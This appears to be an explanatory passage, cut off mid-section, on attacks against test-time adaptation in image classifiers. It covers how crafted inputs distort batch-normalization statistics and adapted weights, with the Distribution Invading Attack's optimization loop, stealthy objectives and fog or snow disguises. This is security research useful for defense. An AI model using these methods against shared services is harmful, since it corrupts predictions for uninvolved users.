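# Malicious test inputs as an attack on test-time adaptation

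## How test-time adaptation makes one prediction depend on other inputs

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning techniques that keep updating a trained model while it is in use, based on the unlabeled inputs it receives for prediction. The purpose is to keep the model accurate on data unlike its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Because incoming inputs change the model, they can also change its predictions for other people's inputs. An attacker can therefore craft inputs that harm users whose own files nobody has touched. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) presented *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* as the first work on this weakness. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) identified it independently in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*.

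### One foggy photograph

Suppose a classifier learned to recognise trucks from photographs taken in clear weather and is then shown a truck in fog. The right label is still "truck", but the fog reduces the contrast, which can push the activations, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next, outside the range that occurred in training. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) traced this shift in networks that processed corrupted images. The later layers then receive values they were not trained to handle.

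Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, define a distribution shift as a difference between training and use in p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y. Most TTA methods address covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. Fog in the test images is an example.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Cong and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The network labeled 93.0% of clean test images correctly, but only 64.8% under heavy simulated fog. The TTA method Tent then adapted the network on ten batches of 200 unlabeled foggy images, which raised accuracy above 80%.

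### The loop

Even without adaptation, services group inputs into batches because, as Nado and colleagues note, graphics processors are more efficient when they process hundreds or thousands of examples at once. TTA uses these batches, and a typical service works as follows.

1. Requests arrive from several users, and the service puts them into one batch.
2. From the whole batch it computes some quantity that needs no labels, and it adjusts part of the model accordingly.
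3. It returns a prediction for each input.
4. It keeps the adjusted model, as a rule, so the next batch meets that model instead of the source model, the one that came out of training.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, write the update as θₜ₊₁ = A(θₜ, Xₜ), where θₜ denotes the model's parameters at step t, Xₜ the entire batch and A the adaptation method. The model then uses θₜ₊₁ to make its predictions for Xₜ. The formula has no term that separates one user's inputs from another's.

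### Batch normalization

Many image networks contain batch normalization (BN) layers, which rescale activations so that they keep to a steady range. For every channel (one of the parallel feature maps in a layer), a BN layer takes an activation x and computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

and then passes on γx̂ + β. Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over all images in the batch and all positions in each image, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training.

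After training, the layer ordinarily stops computing μ and σ² from the data and fixes them at a running average over the training batches. Nado and colleagues point out that one benefit is that the prediction for one input then does not depend on the others in its batch. Their own method, which later papers call TeBN, instead recomputes μ and σ² on each test batch, so each prediction does depend on the other inputs. A batch of foggy images, for example, gets a mean and variance that suit fog. In the experiments in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), TeBN cut the error on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 40.8% to 17.3%. Nado and colleagues warned, however, that the method did less well under more natural kinds of shift.

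A little arithmetic shows the price. Let a fraction ρ of the activations in a channel come from an attacker, with mean m and variance s², and let everyone else's have mean 0 and variance 1. The batch mean becomes ρm, and the batch variance becomes

(1 − ρ) + ρs² + ρ(1 − ρ)m².

The last term grows with the square of the distance between the malicious activations and the rest. As an illustration with invented values, suppose 10 of the 200 images in a batch are malicious, so that ρ is 0.05, and let m be 10 and s² be 1. The mean moves to 0.5 and the variance to 5.75. A benign activation of 1 then becomes about 0.21 instead of staying at 1, although its image has not changed. Every later BN layer repeats the operation on activations that earlier layers have already shifted.

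### Entropy and pseudo-labels

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps the recomputed statistics and adjusts weights as well. Its signal is the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

with the sum running over the classes c. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. With three classes, the prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39 and an even split has 1.10, using natural logarithms. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and so they treated confidence as a stand-in for the missing labels. Tent averages H over the batch and takes a gradient step that lowers it, changing only γ and β in each normalization layer, less than 1% of all parameters. On the heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images this brought the error down further, to 14.3%.

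Two details of Tent matter for attacks. Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which assigns all the probability to the class that is already most probable. Wang and colleagues avoid this by optimizing many predictions together over parameters shared across the batch, so predictions depend on other inputs by design. By default, Tent also predicts before it takes its gradient step, so the step affects the next batch and not the current one.

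Pseudo-labeling also lacks true labels, so it uses the model's most probable class as the label and trains the model to predict it. Since some of these labels are wrong, robust pseudo-labeling (RPL) replaces the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the pseudo-label and q lies between 0 and 1. This limits each image's contribution to the loss to at most 1/q, however improbable its pseudo-label.

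Entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling both train a model on its own unchecked output, which can go wrong even without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues adapted a digit classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), Marsden, Döbler and Yang found that on long streams of corrupted images Tent can collapse until the model predicts only one or a few classes. Much of the later work tries to prevent this. Examples are EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022); SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023); and Marsden and colleagues' ROID. The table lists the methods that researchers have since attacked.

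| Method | What it does with arriving inputs | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| TeBN | Recomputes BN statistics on each batch | Nothing |
| Tent | TeBN, plus an entropy-lowering step on γ and β | γ and β |
| RPL | As Tent, but with pseudo-labels and a loss that tolerates wrong ones | γ and β |
| EATA | As Tent, but only on confident, non-redundant inputs, with a penalty for changing important weights | γ and β |
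| SAR | Lowers entropy on confident inputs, favoring flat regions of the loss; restores the initial weights if the model seems to collapse | Updated weights, until a restoration |
| CoTTA | Learns from predictions averaged over past weights and altered copies of the input; randomly restores some weights | Updated and averaged weights |
| ROID | Learns from confident, diverse inputs; keeps averaging the result with the source weights | Normalization-layer weights |
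| TTT | Trains on a side task (guessing how far an image has been rotated), one image at a time | Weights of the feature extractor |
| DUA | Shifts running BN statistics toward each new image | Running statistics |

### Two routes from one input to another

Wu and colleagues divide the parameters of an adapting model into batch normalization (BN) statistics, weights that the method updates, and weights that stay fixed. An attacker can affect other users' predictions through the statistics or the updated weights.

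Malicious inputs change the batch statistics used to make predictions for every input in the same batch. Under TeBN, the effect ends with that batch because the service computes new statistics for the next one. The attacker therefore has to get malicious inputs into the same batch as the victim's input. Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack works mainly through batch statistics.

Weight updates last beyond the current batch. If malicious inputs push γ and β in a harmful direction, the model uses the altered values for the next batch and continues adapting from them. The attack can therefore affect a victim whose input arrives much later. Under Tent's default order, the weight update can only affect later batches, because Tent takes the gradient step after making the current predictions.

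DUA does not fit this division neatly. It changes only statistics, with no gradient step, but its changes persist because each update mixes the new image's statistics into a running average. In Cong and colleagues' settings, the weight given to each new image starts at about 10% and decays toward a floor of 0.5%. A malicious image therefore does more damage early in the stream than late, and its contribution fades slowly once the weight of new images has fallen.

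How much a malicious input can harm later predictions through the model's weights also depends on when the operator resets the model. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* describes three options. The episodic version of Tent restores the source parameters after every batch, the usual online version resets after adapting through a whole test set, and the lifelong version never resets. Resetting after every batch protects later users from altered weights, but it doesn't protect the people who shared the batch, because the batch statistics have already changed their predictions.

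Some methods close both routes by adapting to each input alone and then resetting the model. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) makes several altered copies of an image (with changed colors or crops, for example), averages the model's predictions over the copies, and lowers the entropy of that average in a single gradient step. The adapted model then labels the original image, and MEMO restores the source model before the next one. MEMO can also adjust BN statistics, but it mixes the training values with those of the single image, at a ratio of 16 to 1 in the paper's experiments. No other user's data affect the prediction, so an attacker who submits a malicious image can spoil only the prediction for that image.

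This protection requires both processing each input alone and discarding the changes afterward. TTT and DUA also process images singly, but the versions that researchers attack keep their changes from one image to the next. TTT has an offline version that returns to the source weights each time, but Cong and colleagues set it aside because the online version performs much better. Wu and colleagues left single-input methods out of their study because, although these avoid the risk, they usually perform worse than methods that use a batch. Making the copies also takes computation for every image. A service that adapts on shared batches gains accuracy and speed, and it loses some of that gain if the operator switches to isolated adaptation.

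### How this differs from evasion and from training-data poisoning

The best-known attack on classifiers is evasion. The attacker adds a small perturbation to an image so that a fixed model misclassifies that same image. Here the victim's image stays as the victim took it, and the attacker alters other images that pass through the same model. (Adaptation as a defense against adversarial examples, where a service adapts in order to undo a perturbation in the incoming input, is a different subject.)

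Training-data poisoning is a closer analogy, since there too the attacker's data change the model and harm other people. But a training-data poisoner has to get samples into the training set before deployment, often with labels, whereas an attacker on TTA submits unlabeled inputs to a running service, as any customer does.

Cong and colleagues explain that this makes access easier but the attack itself harder in several respects. Training usually passes over the poisoned samples many times, while TTA methods typically update only once from each input. Most methods change only a small part of the model. Benign inputs keep arriving in the same stream and pull the model back, and the attacker cannot know how many updates have already moved it away from its initial state. Sending very large numbers of queries also risks detection.

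### The shared service and its attacker

All these attacks assume a service where several people's inputs adapt one model. Nguyen and Nguyen describe each batch as a mixture of benign inputs, the victim's inputs and the attacker's, and note that these roles need not be separate accounts. The assumption is substantial because, if an operator runs many copies of the model in different places or gives each customer a separate copy, the attacker has to reach the copy that serves the victim. For the batch-statistics route, the attacker also has to reach it at the right moment.

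Attackers of such a service may have different goals. A targeted attack tries to give one chosen input a chosen wrong label, while an indiscriminate attack tries to raise the error on all benign inputs. Wu and colleagues also study a stealthy targeted attack, which tries to leave everyone else's predictions intact because a general fall in accuracy might alert the operator. Nguyen and Nguyen study an attack on any input that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses.

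Attack success rate (ASR) therefore has different meanings. For Wu and colleagues' targeted attacks, it is the share of attempts in which the chosen input received the chosen label. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the classification error on benign inputs, which is above zero even without an attack. For example, Wu and colleagues measured an error of 10.73% on moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images with TeBN and no malicious inputs. When ASR is defined this way, the increase over the unattacked error measures the attack's effect better than the rate itself.

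Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary even more than those about the attacker's aims. Wu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the current weights and can see the other inputs in the batch. They mention a malicious insider as someone who might have both kinds of access. Su and colleagues think this assumes too much, because the weights change with every batch on the operator's machines and a cloud service does not normally show one customer another's queries. Their grey-box attacker knows only the architecture and the initial weights, which is realistic enough if the operator started from a public model. Nguyen and Nguyen give their attacker the same knowledge and also assume that the attacker does not know which adaptation method is running.

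A black-box attacker knows neither the model's architecture nor its weights. Cong and colleagues' attacker is in this position and crafts the inputs using a surrogate model, a local stand-in trained on similar data. Su and colleagues classify this attack as grey-box, but it is black-box by the definitions here. It does assume that the attacker knows the adaptation method, which Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker does not know. The labels therefore do not rank the attacks by the strength of their assumptions, and a fair comparison has to consider assumptions about weights, adaptation method and other users' inputs separately.

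### Benchmarks, and the question of real incidents

The standard test data come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption to ImageNet's validation images, which cover 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives the 75 versions of ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were built the same way from the smaller CIFAR images, with 10 and 100 classes respectively.

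Corruption severity affects all the results that follow. Wu and colleagues attack models at level 3, the middle of the scale, while Cong and colleagues use level 5 for their corrupted images. With TeBN and a 26-layer network, the error on CIFAR-10-C without an attack is 10.73% in Wu and colleagues' tests at level 3 and 17.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests at level 5. Two attacks that reach the same final error may therefore have raised it by different amounts.

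The benchmarks also measure corruption robustness, which is narrower than security. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as average accuracy over corruptions that arise without regard to the model, whereas adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy over small changes tailored to the model. A TTA method can have high average accuracy and still be very vulnerable to these tailored changes.

The evidence for these attacks comes from experiments in which Wu, Cong, Su, Nguyen and their respective co-authors set up the model, the ordinary users and the attacker themselves. Cong and colleagues name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis among the fields that have adopted TTA, but accuracy on CIFAR images does not show how many operators in those fields let strangers' inputs adapt a shared model, or whether anyone has yet attacked a deployed service in this way.

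## Attacks through shared batch statistics

Shifted batch statistics can erase the activations of other people's images as well as shrink them. Suppose again that a batch of 200 images contains ten malicious ones, and that each image contributes one activation to a BN channel. The 190 benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and this time the ten malicious ones all equal 10. The batch mean is then 0.5 and the standard deviation about 2.39. If the learned scale is 1 and the learned shift is 0, the layer turns a benign activation of 0.3 into (0.3 − 0.5) / 2.39, about −0.08. BN layers usually feed a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation becomes zero. Without the attacker, the ReLU would have output 0.3.

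The ReLU also removes every benign activation between 0 and 0.5. If the benign activations follow a standard normal distribution, that is 19% of them, or 38% of those that would otherwise have passed through. Larger activations still pass through but shrink, so that 2 becomes 0.63. If the attacker instead uses ten activations of −10, the mean moves to −0.5, and a benign activation of −0.3, which the ReLU would normally have removed, becomes about +0.08 and passes through. An attacker can therefore switch features off or on in other people's images by choosing the sign of the outliers.

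Wu and colleagues derive how strongly one activation in a channel affects another. Let a be the victim's activation, x a malicious one, n the number of activations in the channel, and â and x̂ the values after normalization. Then

∂â/∂x = −(1 + â·x̂) / (nσ).

The last line of the printed derivation has a minus sign inside the bracket, but the line before it leads to a plus. The 1 in the bracket comes from the batch mean, and the product â·x̂ comes from the variance. Each malicious activation has a weight of only 1/n, so the attacker needs either many of them or extreme ones. Extreme ones act mostly through the variance, and an outlier in either direction pulls a victim's strong activation toward zero. But a victim's activation close to the mean responds mainly to the shift of the mean.

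### From one channel to a wrong label

One distorted channel rarely decides a label, but the networks in these experiments apply BN many times. The 26-layer ResNet that Wu and colleagues use has 28 BN layers, and their 50-layer ResNet has 53. After each ReLU, a convolution computes weighted sums over many channels, so a channel that has lost a third of its active values changes the sums that reach the next BN layer. That layer computes a new mean and variance from a batch that still includes the malicious images. Uniform shrinking alone would do little harm, since the next BN layer rescales its input, but rescaling a channel cannot restore values that the ReLU has set to zero.

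The attacker controls only the pixels of the malicious images, so they can't set a channel to 10 directly. Each pixel influences many channels in many layers. The attacker can use gradient descent to search for pixels that shift the statistics in a useful combination, because every step from those pixels to the victim's prediction is differentiable.

Wu and colleagues compared histograms of the means and variances in each of the 53 BN layers with and without an attack. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to match the other. The distance stayed low in most layers and jumped in the last few, most of all in layer 52, so the toy example exaggerates what happens early in the network. The histograms don't show why the shift is concentrated in the last layers. Small changes in early layers may grow as they pass through the network,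 which would fit the compounding just described. The attacker's loss may also have the most effect on the last layers because it depends most directly on them.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

The Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) automates the search for such pixels. The attacker sees the current weights and the benign images and can add a limited number of images to the batch, but can't change the benign images or access the training data or training process. In the main experiments, the added images can have any valid pixel values, because the attacker doesn't alter the victim's image and so has no change to hide.

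Call the malicious images M, the benign ones U, and the whole batch B = M ∪ U. Write S for the batch statistics, W for the weights that the TTA method updates and F for the fixed weights. If T is the loss that the TTA method minimizes (entropy, in Tent's case) and J is the attacker's own loss, the attacker solves

minimize J(S, W*, F) over M,

where S = {μ(B), σ²(B)} and W* = the W that minimizes T(B; W, S, F).

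Choosing the malicious images is a bilevel problem, one optimization nested inside another. The attacker's best images depend on the adapted weights W*, which come from minimizing a loss over a batch that contains those images.

Solving the bilevel problem exactly would be awkward. TTA methods usually take only one gradient step per batch, so W* reduces to W − η ∂T/∂W, where η is the learning rate, but the attacker would still have to differentiate through that step. Wu and colleagues argue that a single short step hardly changes the weights, so they set W* ≈ W and drop the inner problem. The statistics S need no such approximation because they are a plain average over the batch and involve no inner gradient. This leaves a single-level optimization, which the attacker can solve without knowing which TTA method the operator runs.

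Skipping the attack's inner step made it about ten times faster and usually changed its success rate by less than one percentage point. With 10 malicious images on ImageNet-C, for example, the attack on Tent succeeded in 98.67% of trials without the inner step and 98.40% with it.

The shortcut of ignoring the weight update works less well when the weights move further. Wu and colleagues found that five malicious images succeeded against Tent on ImageNet-C 75.73% of the time. The success rate was 52.00% when they raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005, and 58.13% when they instead took five gradient steps per batch rather than one. With 20 malicious images, it stayed above 98% in both tests. The lower rates apply to an attacker who ignores the weight update. Wu and colleagues did not report whether an attacker who models the larger update would do better, so the results don't show that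 larger updates protect the model. The higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on benign images by about four points.

The attacker searches using projected gradient descent, the standard method for crafting adversarial images. They start from some initial images and repeat the following steps 500 times.

1. Put the current malicious images and the benign images together into one batch.
2. Run the batch through the network and compute the mean and variance in each BN layer.
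3. Optionally, apply the TTA method's weight update. (Most experiments skip this.)
4. Compute the attacker's loss on the benign images and its gradient with respect to the malicious pixels.
5. Move every malicious pixel by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the result to the valid range.

The loss in step 4 depends on predictions for images the attacker does not modify. The gradient reaches the malicious pixels because those predictions depend on means and variances computed partly from them. Over 500 steps, a pixel's value can move by almost twice the full brightness range, so the starting image does not meaningfully limit the result.

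The same loop serves three aims, which differ only in J. Let CE be the cross-entropy loss for the stated label.

- **Targeted:** J = CE(f(v), y′), where v is the victim's image and y′ is the wrong label that the attacker wants for it.
- **Indiscriminate:** J = −CE(f(U), y), where y stands for the true labels of the benign images. Lowering J raises the model's loss on all of them.
- **Stealthy targeted:** J = CE(f(v), y′) + ω·CE(f(U without v), y). The second term rewards the attacker for keeping everyone else's predictions correct, and ω sets how much that counts.

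Unlike the targeted version, the other two need true labels, which is a weakness when the attacker has to guess them.

In a conference talk, Wu and colleagues illustrate the attack with a picture of a fish in a batch of images from an unfamiliar distribution. The adapted model labels the picture correctly until malicious images enter the batch, and then labels it a cat.

### How the experiments ran

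Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 images at corruption severity 3, with a 26-layer ResNet for the two CIFAR benchmarks and a 50-layer one for ImageNet-C. They attacked six TTA methods, namely TeBN, Tent and four forms of pseudo-labeling (RPL, hard, soft and conjugate). Hard pseudo-labeling trains toward the most probable class, soft pseudo-labeling trains toward the predicted probabilities, and conjugate pseudo-labeling derives its labels from the form of the loss that trained the source model.

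Each batch was one trial, so the 150,000 images in each CIFAR benchmark gave 750 trials, and 75,000 images from ImageNet-C gave 375. Each targeted trial used a randomly chosen image as the victim and a randomly chosen wrong label as the goal. The adapted weights carried over from one trial to the next, as they would in a running service, except under TeBN, which updates no weights. The attacker always knew the weights at the start of the batch. Tent predicts before updating its weights by default, but in these tests the service updated first, so the update could affect the victim in the same batch.

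### Targeted results

The table gives ASR in its targeted sense.

| Benchmark | Malicious images out of 200 | ASR, TeBN (%) | ASR, Tent (%) | Range over all six methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 23.2–25.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5 | 45.7 | 45.7–55.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8 | 83.9 | 82.9–92.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8 | 26.4 | 26.1–46.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7 | 72.8 | 71.6–93.7 |
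| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100 | 100 | 99.9–100 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8 | 75.7 | 57.9–80.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 92.8–99.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ten malicious images, 5% of the batch, almost always suffice on ImageNet-C but succeed only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. For a success rate near 100% against TeBN, the attacker needs about 16 images on ImageNet-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 64 on CIFAR-10-C. Several differences could explain this gap. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values for the attacker to adjust as a CIFAR image, and the ImageNet network has more BN layers. With 1,000 classes and a benign error near 48%, many victims' images are probably already close to a wrong label. The experiments change all of these at once, so it is unclear which matters most.

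TeBN is the easiest method to attack in every row. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the attack exploiting only the batch statistics, so weight updates disturb it in ways the attacker hasn't planned for. That can't be the whole explanation, because the full bilevel attack, which does plan for the update, did no better against Tent. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, it succeeded in 74.93% of trials, compared with 75.73% for the shortcut and 80.80% against TeBN. The adapted weights may make the victim's correct label harder to change, or the gradient through the inner step may be too unreliable to help. Either way, the protection is small. With 10 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the success rate against the hardest of the six methods to attack was less than seven points below the rate against TeBN.

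They also replaced projected gradient descent with the Greedy Model Space Attack, an optimizer designed for models that adapt at test time. Success rates on the CIFAR benchmarks barely changed (92.93% against 92.80% for 40 images on CIFAR-10-C under TeBN), so the results don't depend on using projected gradient descent.

### Harming everyone, or only one person

In indiscriminate attacks on CIFAR-10-C under TeBN, 10 malicious images raised benign error from about 10.7% to 15.7%, 20 raised it to 20.1% and 40 raised it to 28.0%. On CIFAR-100-C, 40 malicious images raised it from 34.5% to 58.4%. ImageNet-C was again the most vulnerable. Twenty malicious images raised benign error from 47.8% to 79.0% under TeBN, from 45.5% to 75.0% under Tent and from 43.4% to 70.3% under hard pseudo-labeling.

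On ImageNet-C, the attack can make adapting worse than not adapting at all. The source model, which uses its training statistics, had an error of about 60% (39.8% accuracy). TeBN reduced the error to 47.8%, but five malicious images raised it to 57.4%, which removed most of that gain. Ten malicious images, 5% of the batch, raised it to 67.2%, so the other users would have been better off with the source model.

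A targeted attack also does some of this damage unintentionally. On CIFAR-10-C it takes about 40 malicious images to attack one victim image reliably, and images strong enough to do that disturb other predictions too. With the stealthy objective and ω set to 0.1, accuracy on the other benign images dropped by only about 2 points, while the targeted success rate stayed above 75%. Wu and colleagues report that this objective lowered the success rate by roughly ten points, although a Wide ResNet lost considerably more than the other networks they tried.

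Stealth in this sense concerns only the predictions. The 40 strange images remain in the batch for anyone who looks.

### Networks, training recipes and kinds of corruption

If the attack works through BN layers, a network with more of them might be easier to attack. Wu and colleagues compared three networks, using 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C under TeBN. The attack succeeded in 92.8% of trials on ResNet-26 (28 BN layers), 93.7% on a Wide ResNet (25) and 79.1% on VGG-19 (16), which roughly fits the hypothesis.

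With only 10 malicious images, the order reversed. VGG-19 was the easiest to attack at 41.7%, followed by the ResNet at 25.9% and the Wide ResNet at 16.3%. The paper then narrowed its claim to say that more BN layers mean more exposure only once the attacker has enough malicious images. Even this narrower claim rests on only three networks, which also differ in width, residual connections and much else. The paper has no experiment that varies only the number of BN layers, which would be a better test.

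Training on heavily altered images helps slightly. Wu and colleagues tested two such methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, on ImageNet-C. Both make networks more robust to ordinary corruption. With five malicious images under TeBN, AugMix reduced the attack's success rate from 80.8% to 72.5%, and DeepAugment reduced it to 67.2%. With ten, the attack still succeeded in at least 96% of trials. Training on adversarial images reduces the success rate further, but not enough to stop an attacker with more images.

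The kind of corruption matters more. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C under TeBN, the attack succeeded in 48% of trials on images with altered brightness and in every trial on images with defocus blur. Success also rose with severity, so Wu and colleagues' default of severity 3 gives neither the best nor the worst case. They attribute both patterns to confidence, since a model that is less confident about an image is easier to push toward another label. The attack therefore works best in the conditions for which operators want adaptation.

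### Does a smaller batch help?

The shift that malicious activations cause in the mean depends on their share of the batch, not on its size, so a small batch should be about as vulnerable as a large one with the same malicious share. Most of Wu and colleagues' results agree. They fixed the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200 images. Under TeBN on CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate was 60.8% at a batch size of 10 and 55.5% at 200. On ImageNet-C it stayed at essentially 100%, so a single malicious image in a batch of ten was enough. CIFAR-100-C was the exception, where the success rate fell from 93.7% at 200 to 75.3% at 10.

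*MedBN* (2024), which proposes a more robust way to estimate the batch statistics, reports a clearer trend in the other direction. With the malicious share fixed at about 20%, the attack becomes harder as the batch shrinks from 200 images to 16. The paper attributes this to the smaller amount of malicious data in a smaller batch. This is compatible with the arithmetic. The share alone determines how far a given outlier moves one channel, but the attacker has to move thousands of channels in the right combination, and a smaller batch leaves fewer pixels to adjust. It is unclear why CIFAR-10-C shows the effect in one set of experiments and not in the other. On this evidence, an operator could not rely on small batches as a defense, especially on ImageNet-C.

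### Malicious images that look ordinary

Unconstrained malicious images can look like noise, so a service might reject them or not adapt to them. Wu and colleagues therefore tested two ways to disguise them.

An attacker can disguise malicious images by starting from ordinary corrupted images and keeping the change to each pixel value within a bound ε, the usual limit in research on evasion. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, an attack with ε = 32/255 (about an eighth of the brightness range) was nearly as effective as one with no limit. At ε = 8/255, the altered images are almost impossible to tell from the originals. The attack still came close to 100% success with 32 malicious images in the batch of 200, whereas 16 were enough without a limit.

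The other disguise is to hide the attack in the corruption itself, since added snow will not stand out if the service is processing photographs taken in snow. Wu and colleagues added small artificial snowflakes at random places in clean images, then adjusted their intensity and direction to serve the attack. For fog, they adjusted the random process that generates the fog pattern. With twenty such images per batch, the targeted ASR under TeBN was 64% with snow and 84% with fog, and under Tent it was 68% and 76%. Twenty unconstrained images had succeeded in every trial.

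These rates are lower, but the disguise is harder to counter than a pixel-bounded perturbation, because a filter for unusual images would have to distinguish malicious fog from the real fog the model is supposed to adapt to. The estimates are also rougher than those in the main results. Each weather type has only 5,000 images, or 25 batches, so a single success changes the rate by four points.

### Methods that choose their inputs, and models without BN

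EATA and similar methods update the weights using only inputs selected as reliable, but every input in the batch, including any malicious images, still contributes to the means and variances. Wu and colleagues attacked ETA, which has EATA's selection step but not its penalty for changing important weights. On ImageNet-C, attacks with five malicious images succeeded in 41.3% of trials against ETA and 75.7% against Tent. With 20 images, the success rate against ETA was 99.5%. On both CIFAR benchmarks, ETA was at least as vulnerable as Tent.

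Operators cannot easily give up test-time batch statistics. When Wu and colleagues ran the weight-updating methods with training statistics instead, accuracy dropped by roughly 15 to 50 points, depending on the method and benchmark, and the gain from adaptation disappeared. Their defenses therefore blend the two kinds of statistics.

Some networks have no BN layers. They may use group normalization, for example, which rescales each image using only that image's own activations, so one user's image can't affect another's through the normalization layer. DIA's shortcut fails on these networks because it keeps only the batch statistics and ignores the weight update. The attacker must restore the inner step and attack through the weights.

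Wu and colleagues did not report DIA itself on such a network. They attacked TTT instead, using a ResNet with group normalization. The attack aimed at TTT's rotation-guessing side task and involved no optimization: they turned some images upside down and submitted them. An upside-down image plausibly gives the side task a misleading starting point, and the resulting updates change the features on which every later prediction depends. With 10 such images among 200, the benign error rose from 14.5% to 18.8%. With 20 it reached 21.0%, and with 40 it reached 25.4%. (The text of the appendix names CIFAR-10-C as the benchmark, while the caption of the table says ImageNet-C.)

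This result is more important than its size suggests. Removing BN prevents attacks through batch statistics, but a model that keeps learning from its inputs can still be attacked through its weights. In this case, the attacker needs no knowledge of the weights and no access to anyone else's images.

### Assumptions that are hard to meet

In the preprint of their paper, Wu and colleagues concede that knowing the whole test batch, as their attacker does, might be difficult in practice because some users keep their uploaded images secret. They suggest that an attacker could substitute images found online. The published version replaces this concession with experiments.

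In these experiments, Wu and colleagues had the attacker craft malicious images using substitutes for the benign ones. The substitutes were training images with noise added to match the noise on the victim's image. On the Gaussian noise part of ImageNet-C, the success rate of five malicious images fell from 92% to 64% under TeBN and from 92% to 52% under Tent. With ten malicious images, it stayed at 100% under TeBN and fell from 100% to 92% under Tent. A few more malicious images can thus largely make up for the attacker not seeing the benign ones.

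The test only partly relaxes the attack's assumptions. The stand-ins require training data, which the attacker doesn't have under the paper's own threat model. This hardly matters for a public collection such as ImageNet, but it would for a private medical archive. The attacker still has the victim's image and knows the model's weights and the kind of corruption affecting the image.

If the service assigns inputs to batches at random, the attacker also can't know which malicious images will be in the victim's batch, or how many. Wu and colleagues therefore make all the malicious images identical and optimize them for an uncertain number of copies. The attacker then submits enough copies that each batch contains the required share on average. When batches were random and the attacker had no access to benign images, five malicious images per batch succeeded in 60% of trials under TeBN and 44%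 under Tent, and ten succeeded in 100% and 92%. These rates are close to those without random batches, and with 25 trials per setting, a single trial changes the rate by four percentage points. To place ten copies in the victim's batch on average, the attacker has to supply 5% of all the images the service receives over the whole period, which in a busy service is a large and conspicuous amount of traffic. Without random batches, ten well-timed images would be enough.

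In some settings, the attacker must control a large share of the batch, which is a strong assumption. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this for CIFAR-10-C, where near-certain success takes 64 malicious images out of 200, or 32%, far more than a conventional poisoning attack assumes. They respond that operators may not monitor incoming test data. That may be true of some services, but they give no evidence for it.

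In all of Wu and colleagues' experiments, including those that relax other assumptions, the attacker has the network's exact current weights. Under a method such as Tent, the weights change with every batch, so the attacker has to obtain a new copy each time and then complete 500 optimization steps before the service processes the batch. They expect the attack to be harder without the architecture and weights, and suggest crafting the images against several models at once, or against randomly varied versions of the input, so that the images still work on a model the attacker has never seen.

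## Attacks that corrupt the model over a stream of inputs

An attacker who changes the model's weights can stop long before the victim's image arrives, unlike one who changes batch statistics. If a malicious batch lowers γ in one channel from 1 to 0.8, Tent keeps the new value, and the layer multiplies every later activation in that channel by 0.8 until another update changes it. The service keeps no record of which inputs caused which change, so it can't undo only the malicious updates.

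### Why a wrong prediction strengthens itself

A model with two classes, A and B, shows what entropy minimization does to a mistake. The model computes one number for each input, the logit s, and gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It predicts A when s is positive and B when s is negative. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit is

dH/ds = −s·p(1 − p).

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it adds a multiple of s·p(1 − p) to the logit. This moves the logit further from zero, which strengthens whatever the model already predicts. The formula doesn't use the true label, so wrong predictions are strengthened too. If an input belongs to class B but has a logit of 1 (a 73% probability of A), a step with learning rate 1 pushes the logit another 0.197 toward A.

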